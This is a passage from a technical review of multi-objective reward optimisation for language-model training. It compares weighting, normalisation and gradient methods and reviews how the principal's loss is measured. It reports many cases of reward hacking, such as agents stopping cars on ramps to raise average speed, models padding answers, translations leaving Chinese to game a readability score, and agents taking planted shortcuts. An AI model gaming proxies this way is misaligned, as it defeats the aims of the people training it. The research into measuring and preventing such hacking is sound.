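| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
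|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

The differences in format and length are small and could be noise, but accuracy rose without a loss on either. The earlier proof about positive weights implies that the equal-weight run had probably stopped short of its own maximum. Here new weights improved a dominated outcome by leading training to a better one. They did not restore what the model had lost, because its accuracy was 55.9 before any of this training.

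## How is the principal's loss measured?

Measuring the principal's loss requires scores for what the principal wants and an alternative to compare against. For example, the equal-weight run counts as dominated because its scores were lower than another run's. Ideally the scores do not come from the training reward, because training raises that reward whether or not the principal benefits. Researchers instead use a true reward that they withhold from training, a stronger reward model, or judges. They compare outcomes with a domination test, a regret calculation or a hypervolume.

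### Withholding the true reward

In a simulation, researchers can write down what the principal wants, train an agent on something slightly different, and score the result on the original. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine flawed proxies in four environments. The agents drove cars in a traffic simulator, set social distancing rules in a COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and played the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies had three kinds of error:

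- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right aims in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- **Ontological error:** the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as high average speed instead of short commutes.
- **Scope error:** the proxy covers too small an area, such as speed on highways only, which can push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues trained agents of very different sizes on each of nine proxy rewards and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. For five of the proxies, more capable agents got a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden.

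| Error | Proxies | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured high average speed. Small agents learned to merge onto the highway. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

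Misweighting, which new weights can fix, did the least damage, but nine proxies are too few to generalise from. One of the misweighted proxies counted as harmless, in Riverraid, also lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

A positive correlation between a proxy and the true reward does not guarantee that training on the proxy will raise the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tasks, including ones where the true reward fell. The correlation was weaker in trained agents than in the same agents early in training, so a developer who checked it before training would have overestimated it.

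The method's main weakness is that the researchers decide what the true reward is. In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of health risk, and the true reward was expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger agents reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. That is a loss for a patient who struggles to pay, but a patient with free insulin might consider the proxy the true reward and see no loss.

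Outside a simulation, the true reward is usually unavailable, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without it. Their detectors measured how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

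### Gold reward models

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, and measuring small differences with human judges takes a great many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score for the policy.

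They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed this formula:

gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

Gao and colleagues model the principal's gain over the starting policy under best-of-n sampling as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. Beyond that, the principal would have been better off with the starting policy. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

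Larger proxies and more training data reduced the loss. A larger policy did not increase the loss. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues' larger agents often did worse, but those agents varied in size by a factor of a hundred or more, and their proxies contained deliberate errors. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

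Gold models have been standard in this research since then. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the way human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found the same rise and fall.

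Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 12 per cent. If K is well above log M, the extra freedom brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

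These experiments measure how much a principal loses when a small proxy model imperfectly copies the preferences of a large "gold" model. The gold model's own errors do not show up as losses. If the gold model gives higher scores to long answers, the proxies will learn to do the same, and a policy that pads its answers will seem to improve. If the gold model ignores one of the principal's aims, a policy can stop serving that aim without lowering any score.

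### Judges

Human judges can notice problems that no reward model scores. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a policy over-optimised a learned reward for summarising text, and people rated its summaries worse. But people judge what they can see at the time. For example, GPT-4o's users preferred the sycophantic update in A/B tests.

Language models are cheaper judges than people. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to judge how often AI agents took shortcuts that the researchers had planted in machine learning tasks. The two judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. People then labelled 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were difficult. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs.

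These percentages understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs. On hard cases, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, since the two models matched the human label on only 18 of the 23 runs where they agreed.

### Testing for domination

Once there are separate scores for each quality, the simplest comparison is to check whether one outcome dominates another, which requires no weights. The results for Qwen3-4B in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* are a good example. They are averages over three sets of mathematics problems, out of 100:

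| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Static weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Static weights stay equal throughout training. DRBO-delta gives more weight to rewards that are improving, and AMRP gives more to rewards that are low, unstable or stagnant.

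DRBO-delta dominates static weights, even on the signals that both runs trained on. Neither AMRP nor DRBO-delta dominates the other, because AMRP is more accurate and DRBO-delta is better on format and length. AMRP is the only one of the three methods that dominates the untrained model, since the other two lost accuracy.

Whether DRBO-delta dominates static weights depends on how the results are averaged. On the AIME problems alone, it raised accuracy from 6.8 to 17.9 but scored about two points lower than static weights on format and length, so it no longer dominates. It would take repeated runs to tell whether the two-point difference is noise.

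A domination test also compares only the outcomes that someone has produced, so a policy that nothing in the table dominates might still be far from the Pareto front. The test becomes less informative as the number of measures grows. If two outcomes had unrelated scores on three measures, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time. With ten measures, this would happen about once in 512 comparisons, so a developer who tracks many qualities will rarely find a dominated outcome, even if some outcomes are very bad.

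### Regret for stated weights

Regret measures the size of a loss. For a principal whose weights are w, it is

regret = weighted score of the best available policy − weighted score of the chosen policy

Wang and Huang define the principal's loss this way, and the 17 per cent loss in the earlier two-aim example is also a regret. In their model, the best policy can be calculated. In practice, developers know only the policies they have trained, so the regret they calculate is a lower bound on the true regret.

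Here are the regrets for the three trained models, with the rest of the weight split equally between format and length:

| Weight on accuracy | Static weights | DRBO-delta | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5.4 | 0 | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | 8.7 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 0 |

The first row gives the same comparison as the plain mean, which the researchers report as an "Overall" score. Static weights rank above AMRP there, although they left the model far less accurate. AMRP overtakes static weights when the weight on accuracy passes about 0.51, and overtakes DRBO-delta at about 0.73. The static run has some regret whatever the weights, because DRBO-delta dominates it.

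Someone who wants correct answers and sees the format as a convenience would probably choose a weight above 0.73, but we can't use regret to check whether that weight is right. Any flaw in the scores also carries over to the regret, and a weighted sum can be the wrong formula if the principal needs every quality in the same response.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a whole set of outcomes without using weights. Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the volume of the region that the set dominates, down to a reference point that is worse than the whole front on every objective. With one outcome and two measures, the region is a rectangle:

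hypervolume = (score 1 − reference 1) × (score 2 − reference 2)

The hypervolume of several outcomes is the total area that their rectangles cover, with any overlap counted once. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the true Pareto front. According to Kanazawa and Gupta, it is the only measure of a single set known to be Pareto compliant, meaning that if one set dominates another, hypervolume never ranks the dominating set lower.

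On accuracy and format, with a reference point of (0, 0), DRBO-delta's rectangle has an area of 51.15 × 95.59, or about 4,889, and AMRP's has an area of 60.72 × 70.19, or about 4,262. The rectangles overlap, and together they cover about 5,561. Adding the static run doesn't change this total because its rectangle lies entirely inside DRBO-delta's.

The order reverses if the reference point is (50, 0):

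| Reference point (accuracy, format) | DRBO-delta | AMRP |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4,889 | 4,262 |
| (50, 0) | 110 | 752 |

With the reference point at (50, 0), DRBO-delta gets credit for only 1.15 points of accuracy, and AMRP for 10.72. Any reference accuracy above about 25 puts AMRP ahead. If the reference point were the untrained model, at 55.9 for accuracy, DRBO-delta would get no credit. The choice of reference point therefore affects the ranking somewhat as weights would, but less openly, so readers need to know the reference point to interpret a claim that one method has a higher hypervolume.

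Hypervolume can also hide bad outcomes. In Jiang and colleagues' city simulation, the method with the highest hypervolume on most problems often produced mostly dominated solutions. A few good solutions can cover a large region, and dominated ones don't change its size. A principal who asks for a particular trade-off may get a dominated solution.

Jiang and colleagues used an ordering score alongside hypervolume to measure whether an objective improves when the user gives it more weight. On one problem with 100 resources and 100 demands, their best graph-based network found better outcomes overall than a simpler network, with about four times the hypervolume, but it was worse at giving users the outcomes they asked for, with an ordering score of 0.67 against 0.86.

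The computation these measures require grows quickly with the number of objectives. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 combinations to test for two objectives, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

### Why the training signals can't reveal their own errors

Developers often plot a Pareto front from the same signals they used in training. Such a plot can show that one run settled on an outcome that another run beat on every signal, as happened with static weights, but it can't show that a signal is wrong.

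In the earlier example, Policy Z scored (0.8, 0.9) on the two signals and Policy X scored (0.6, 0.4). Z dominates X on the signals, has no regret under any weights, and has a hypervolume of 0.72 against X's 0.24, measured from (0, 0). Z would be the right choice if the signals measured the principal's aims exactly, but in that example they didn't, and X was better on both aims. These metrics are the same in both cases because they are computed only from the signals. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs a measurement that would differ between them, such as a human judgment or a check against known answers.

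Testing on new prompts does not solve the problem of scoring a model with the reward model it was trained on. In another experiment in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, then used ArmoRM to score its answers to held-out prompts. The average rose from 57.9 to 78.9 with static weights and to 79.5 with AMRP. This shows that the models learned to score higher on ArmoRM on unfamiliar prompts, which optimising a fixed reward model almost always achieves. It does not show whether people would find the answers equally improved. The researchers accept that AMRP does not validate the rewards and is no substitute for human evaluation. The mathematics results are more convincing because accuracy there means matching a known answer.

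### Predicting the loss before training

A developer would rather learn about a loss before paying for the training run. The usual early check is a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it prefers the better of two responses in a benchmark. Accuracy is a poor guide to the results of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models.

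In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight strong reward models scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy was trained on the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) suggests that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking matters more than a small gain on a benchmark where most scores are already above 90. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, which did not happen with its 72-billion-parameter one.

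Judging a reward model's explanations as well as its verdicts may better predict how well policies trained on it perform. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366 with policy performance, while a score that also judged the explanations had a correlation of 0.947. That score did about as well on two other benchmarks. The researchers proposed it themselves, and such high correlations need confirming on other reward models.

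None of these checks predicts which of the principal's aims will suffer. Wang and Huang's distortion index is meant to do that, but they left testing it to future work. Nadaf (2026) implements a version of the index in *reward-lens*, a library for examining the internal workings of reward models. This version gives a high distortion score to qualities that a set of evaluation probes covers poorly. Nadaf proposes testing it by leaving one quality out of the evaluation, computing the index, training a policy, and checking whether that quality is the one that gets worse, but has not yet run this experiment.

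Nadaf also acknowledges that the library's default probes for biases such as flattery and length use only one to three pairs of responses each, so the results are rough. In the main experiment, the components that seemed to contribute most to a reward model's score were not the ones whose removal or replacement changed it most. The average rank correlation between apparent contribution and measured effect was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, so inferring a reward model's priorities from its components may be misleading.

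*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a tool that has passed a real test on a narrower question, predicting when reward hacking will take over a training run. It defines takeover as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit a loophole. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. It learns from earlier runs how each batch of responses changes those probabilities, then simulates a new run many times.

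Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten coding runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would start under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67, because hacking can start at very different times in identical runs. The initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict the onset. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, the model trained for 96.6 per cent longer before hacking took over.

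SimHack requires reference runs on the same prompts and an existing detector for the hack. It can therefore warn a developer about a known loophole, but not about a loss that nobody has thought to measure.

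## Does rebalancing the signals during training help?

Rebalancing often helps when an easy signal is crowding out a hard one. On some tasks, rescaling or reweighting the signals recovers most of the accuracy that an equally weighted sum loses. The gains are small where the signals already improve together. Researchers have rarely compared these methods with well-tuned fixed weights. Rebalancing does not help when every signal gives the wrong response a higher score.

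### Normalising each signal separately

GRPO adds up a response's rewards, then standardises the total within the group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) standardises each signal before adding them up. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, uses the same idea with a further step.

Suppose a group contains one correct but long answer, two short wrong ones and one long wrong one:

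| Response | Correctness | Brevity | GRPO on the sum | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, short (two responses) | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO scores the three responses with a total reward of 1 equally. When each reward is normalised separately, correctness has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct answer gets +1.73 for correctness and the others get −0.58. Brevity has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so short answers get +1 and long ones get −1. The correct answer then scores highest because fewer responses earned the correctness reward.

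If a share q of the group passes a check, the gap between passing and failing it is 1/√(q(1 − q)). That gap is smallest when half the group passes and grows towards both ends, so a check that nearly every response passes counts as much as one that hardly any pass. In a group of eight with one long correct answer and seven short wrong ones, the gaps for correctness and brevity are equal and cancel out, so every response gets an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from its only correct answer. This may partly explain why MO-GRPO ended in bare guesses in the *Multi-Reward Hacking* experiments.

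GDPO also standardises the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that their size does not grow with the number of signals. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge. GDPO applies the developer's weights after normalising each signal, which fixes a fault in GRPO. In the earlier group of eight, with two short answers and no correct one, GRPO gave each short answer an advantage of +1.73 however small the weight on brevity. With a weight of 0.1, GDPO reduces this to 0.17, then rescales all the groups by the same factor. Brevity therefore keeps its small influence as long as some other groups in the batch contain a correct answer.

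Signals can also differ in scale. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for unrelated signals and large groups, the correlation between a signal and GRPO's advantage is the signal's standard deviation divided by the total's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage barely reflects the first signal. Normalising each signal separately makes both correlations 0.71.

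### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, the hardest of their five tests:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
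| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO here on both signals for every model, so GRPO had stopped short of what the models could learn. But every model was less accurate after GDPO training than before it. That may be acceptable to a principal who pays for every token, but probably not to one who needs the right answer. On the other four tests, the smallest model was always more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO. The two larger models were sometimes more accurate with GRPO, by less than a point.

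Separate normalisation did not stop the drift towards the easy reward. Under both GDPO and GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but it recovered less with GRPO and began to decline after about 400 steps. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed it.

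On a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs when trained with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Correct formatting averaged 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3 per cent and the model never learned the format.

Other groups have found similar gains. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* reports that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in mathematics experiments was 52.5 with GDPO and equal weights, against 37.5 with GRPO, though its format score was lower, at 86.2 against 94.4. PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second model instead of comparing responses within a group, reached an accuracy of 54.3 with equal weights. Much of the accuracy loss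 in that experiment came from GRPO, and a developer could have avoided it by using PPO, without rebalancing the signals. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its peak accuracy with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then declined when the researchers simply combined the signals.

### When an equal footing is the wrong footing

Giving every signal the same scale is also a choice about how to trade them off. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can cause problems when objectives such as safety and style differ in importance, or when some reward models are less reliable than others.

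Developers sometimes express priorities through the size of a reward. *Plan-R1* (2025), on route planning for vehicles, warns that dividing by the group's standard deviation can distort these priorities. Suppose one of eight planned routes causes a crash and scores −10, while in another group one of eight is slightly jerky and scores −0.1. If all the other routes score 0, the crash and the jerky ride both get −2.65 after standardising. Normalising each signal separately does the same to each one and also magnifies noise. If noise makes a reward model's scores for eight responses differ by only a hundredth of a point, those differences will count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

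A developer can avoid some of this by measuring each signal's mean and standard deviation once before training and keeping them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation and found no reward hacking and little difference from MO-GRPO. They concluded that the signals need a reasonable scale, not standardisation within each group. But the fixed values suited only the data they came from, and training became unstable on other sets of texts.

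Treating conflicting signals equally can also leave a model close to where it started. In a test with a reward model that favours long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length, Qwen scored 5.55 and 0.42 before training and 5.51 and 0.44 after MO-GRPO. After GRPO, it scored 5.81 and 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting point as the best behaviour in such cases, but that is true only if the principal liked the original balance.

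### Changing the weights during training

Other methods leave the scale alone and change the weights as training proceeds. Dynamic reward weighting, by Lu and colleagues, comes in two versions. The hypervolume-guided version requires the developer to choose the weights and works as follows:

1. After each training step, score the model on a validation set.
2. Calculate how much hypervolume these scores add to the best outcomes found so far. Call this ΔHV.
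3. Multiply all the rewards in the next step by 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV), which is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 if it has made a lot.

Scaling all the signals by the same factor changes the size of the rewards but not the balance between the signals. With standard GRPO it should have no effect, because the factor multiplies R, μ and σ alike and cancels out of (R − μ)/σ. Lu and colleagues' GRPO results fit this. Compared with fixed weights, accuracy changed from 0.832 to 0.850 under one set of weights, from 0.832 to 0.825 under another and from 0.837 to 0.840 under a third. These differences may be mostly noise, unless their version of GRPO skips the division. With simpler algorithms that don't standardise, the factor changes the step size.

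Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, argue that the raw hypervolume signal is too noisy for agents that use tools, since one lucky result can distort it. They use a moving average instead, then switch to ranking the responses in each group by Pareto dominance.

Lu and colleagues' second version uses the gradients to estimate how much progress on each objective would improve overall performance, and shifts weight towards the objectives with the most room for improvement. On Qwen3-8B, it produced a better Pareto front than fixed weights from three different starting points. The gains were limited on two other 8-billion-parameter models, Ministral and Llama 3.1, where shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy. Lu and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already brought these models near their limits,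 or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some objectives. The fall in Qwen2.5-7B-Base's accuracy in Lu and Jiang's later tests also happened under dynamic reward weighting.

### DRBO and AMRP

DRBO, a 2025 method, offers both the delta rule described earlier and an inverse rule that gives more weight to signals with low scores. Which rule works better depends on the task. In the experiments that produced AMRP, the delta rule was more accurate on mathematics (51.2 against 43.5), but the inverse rule did better overall at answering questions with citations.

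AMRP combines three measurements, which its developers call gates. For each signal, it keeps a moving average μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the average, Δ. With the default settings and m as the mean of all the signals' averages, the gates are:

- shortfall: S = ln(1 + e^(5(m − μ)))
- volatility: V = 1 + σ/μ
- progress: P = ln(1 + e^(−5Δ))

AMRP weights each signal in proportion to its priority, S × V × P. Suppose 20 per cent of responses are correct, 90 per cent pass the format check and 90 per cent pass the length check, and none of these rates is changing. Correctness then has a shortfall gate of 2.43 and a volatility gate of 3, while format and length each have a shortfall gate of 0.27 and a volatility gate of 1.33. The weights are about 2.73 for correctness and 0.14 each for format and length, instead of 1 for each signal.

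On the citation task, using AMRP instead of equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4, so the run with equal weights was dominated on both signals. AMRP also raised accuracy when combined with GDPO (from 52.5 to 57.2) and PPO (from 54.3 to 57.8). The gains were small on open-ended chat, where the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence rise together anyway.

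How much each gate contributes is less certain. Removing any one of them reduced average accuracy from 60.7 to about 57. But if a signal's average rises by 0.01 in a step, its progress gate changes by less than 4 per cent, which seems too little to explain that loss. Some of the difference may be noise between runs.

AMRP raises the weight of whichever signal is lagging, and in these experiments that was the signal the principal cared about most. But it would also raise the weight of a faulty signal that lags. If a bug made the format check reject 99 per cent of responses, while 50 per cent of answers were correct and 90 per cent were short enough, AMRP would give the format check about 95 per cent of the total weight. The rule can also override the developer's preferences. When the researchers set AMRP to favour accuracy twice as much as format or length, average accuracy was 60.2, against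 60.7 without that setting.

### COVER's covariance floor

COVER, by Lu and Jiang, builds on their finding that an objective tends to rise if its reward covaries positively with the combined score. After each step, COVER does the following:

1. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between an objective's reward and the push that training gives each response, including the effect of clipping.
2. Average this over the batch and update a moving average.
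3. If the moving average is below a target, raise the objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. Otherwise, leave the weight alone.

COVER never lowers a weight, so an objective loses influence only when other objectives' weights rise. The covariance target is above zero because a small positive covariance means slow progress that noise can easily reverse.

On MATH-500, COVER raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, and accuracy ended 0.101 below its peak instead of 0.149. However, conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. On the programming test MBPP, the pass rate fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141, but conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. In both cases the principal gets a different and probably better trade-off, but the new outcome doesn't dominate the old one because conciseness is lower.

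COVER changed little where the objectives already improved together. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, accuracy was 0.830 with COVER and 0.848 with equal weights, and conciseness was slightly higher with COVER. COVER did not prevent news summaries from shrinking to a few words. Of the targets Lu and Jiang tried on a 7-billion-parameter model, only one reliably helped. They think COVER works best when an objective declines gradually, because COVER then has time to respond.

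The best MATH-500 result came with a covariance target of 0.40. The covariance usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74 per cent of the total. With a target of 0.15, inside the usual range, COVER did no better than equal weights (0.351 against 0.358). The successful version therefore behaved more like a schedule that steadily favours accuracy than a controller that responds to problems during training, and a large fixed weight on accuracy might have done as well.

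### Combining gradients instead of rewards

MGDA and CAGrad combine the objectives' gradients instead of their rewards. MGDA uses the weighted average of the gradients that is closest to zero. If format has the gradient (3, 0) and correctness has (0, 1), MGDA puts a weight of 0.1 on format and 0.9 on correctness, which gives (0.3, 0.9). Both objectives then improve at the same rate, although format has a much larger gradient.

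The same rule can backfire once the easy objective is nearly complete. If format's gradient shrinks to (0.1, 0), MGDA puts 99 per cent of the weight on format and learning on correctness almost stops. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in practice, implementations rescale the gradients first. This may soften the effect.

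Unlike MGDA, CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) can follow the developer's weights, because it starts from a weighted average of the gradients. It then picks the direction within a set distance of that average that makes the smallest improvement across the objectives as large as possible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that this correction can become unstable when developers fine-tune language models. Because the models have so many parameters, the gradients are noisy, and the correction can push the model too far towards an objective that the developer gave a low weight.

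Chen and colleagues cap each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity, and CAGrad's correction would use 0.1 and 0.9, the cap changes the correction's shares to 0.1 and 0.2. The correction then favours brevity two to one instead of nine to one. The researchers applied this to training directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. On summarisation and safety tasks, their method achieved better trade-offs than earlier multi-objective methods across three families of models.

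They also prove that if the method converges, it converges to a stationary point of the ordinary weighted sum. Training with fixed weights can stop at the same points, so any improvement must come from reaching a better one.

### The case for fixed weights

Researchers in multitask learning, which trains one model on several tasks at once, have argued for years about whether rebalancing helps. They proposed several special optimisers, including MGDA, and usually reported that these beat training on a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Two studies in 2022 disputed those results.

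Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into pairs of languages. They traced a trade-off curve using fixed weights, with French making up 10 to 90 per cent of the training examples, and compared it with the results of five multi-task optimisers. For French and Chinese, every optimiser's results fell on the curve. The optimisers' weights hardly changed during most runs. For French and Romanian, a fixed weighting of about 0.3 and 0.7 did better on new text than any of the optimisers.

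Xin and colleagues attribute many of the published gains to weak baselines. Results varied six to seven times as much across just a few learning rates as across random seeds, so repeating runs with different seeds is not enough to show that a method is better. Calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. When they used the extra computation for a larger model instead, the larger model did better on both languages at every trade-off.

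Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler baseline, the plain sum of the losses plus standard techniques to prevent overfitting. No special optimiser consistently beat it, including in their reinforcement learning tests. They think many of these optimisers work partly by reducing overfitting.

Later work supports fixed weights but points to a practical problem with them. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that gradient-based methods use a lot of memory, but that searching for good fixed weights takes more compute as the number of tasks grows. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this search with *AutoScale*. They found that good weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and they use measurements like this to choose fixed weights in a short first phase.

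These results may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning on language models. In translation, the training examples stay the same whatever the weights are. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so bad weights early on can stop it producing the correct answers it would need to learn from later. Fixed weights did fail in several of the experiments described earlier. A weight of 0.9 on correctness did not prevent guessing, and AMRP was much more accurate than fixed weights that favoured accuracy two to one.

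Even so, the comparisons cover few sets of fixed weights. Lu and colleagues compared their method with three, and the AMRP paper tried two in its mathematics experiments. Neither comes close to the whole curve that Xin and colleagues traced. A developer who can afford several training runs should probably try fixed weights with GDPO or PPO before using a more complicated rule.

### When every signal is wrong in the same way

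Rebalancing can restore progress on a signal that training has neglected, and it can move the model to a different trade-off. But normalising or reweighting rewards cannot reverse the order of two responses when one beats the other on every signal. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation never changes which response scores higher on a signal, so the better response keeps the higher advantage under any positive weights, fixed or changing.

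In the earlier example, response Z scored highest on both signals, although X was better on both of the principal's aims. If X, Y and Z appear in one group, normalising each signal separately gives Z an advantage of +2.73, X −0.78 and Y −1.96, so training still selects Z. Combining gradients doesn't help either, because both gradients increase the probability of Z.

Rebalancing can limit the damage from a faulty signal if another signal penalises the behaviour that exploits it. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability measure did not check the language. With GRPO, the model learned to exploit this, and the share of translations that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7 per cent before training to 68.7 per cent. With MO-GRPO, which rebalances the rewards during training, the share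 was 5.6 per cent, because the accuracy reward kept enough influence to penalise these translations.

Ichihara and colleagues then corrected the readability reward by adding a large penalty for any output that was not in Chinese. The share of such outputs fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. They also used GPT-4o mini to compare the translations with those of the untrained model. With the original reward, it chose GRPO's translations 33.2 per cent of the time and MO-GRPO's 71.7 per cent. With the corrected reward, the figures were 71.5 and 74.0 per cent, so correcting the readability reward improved ordinary GRPO about as much as rebalancing had.

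## Does giving one signal priority help?

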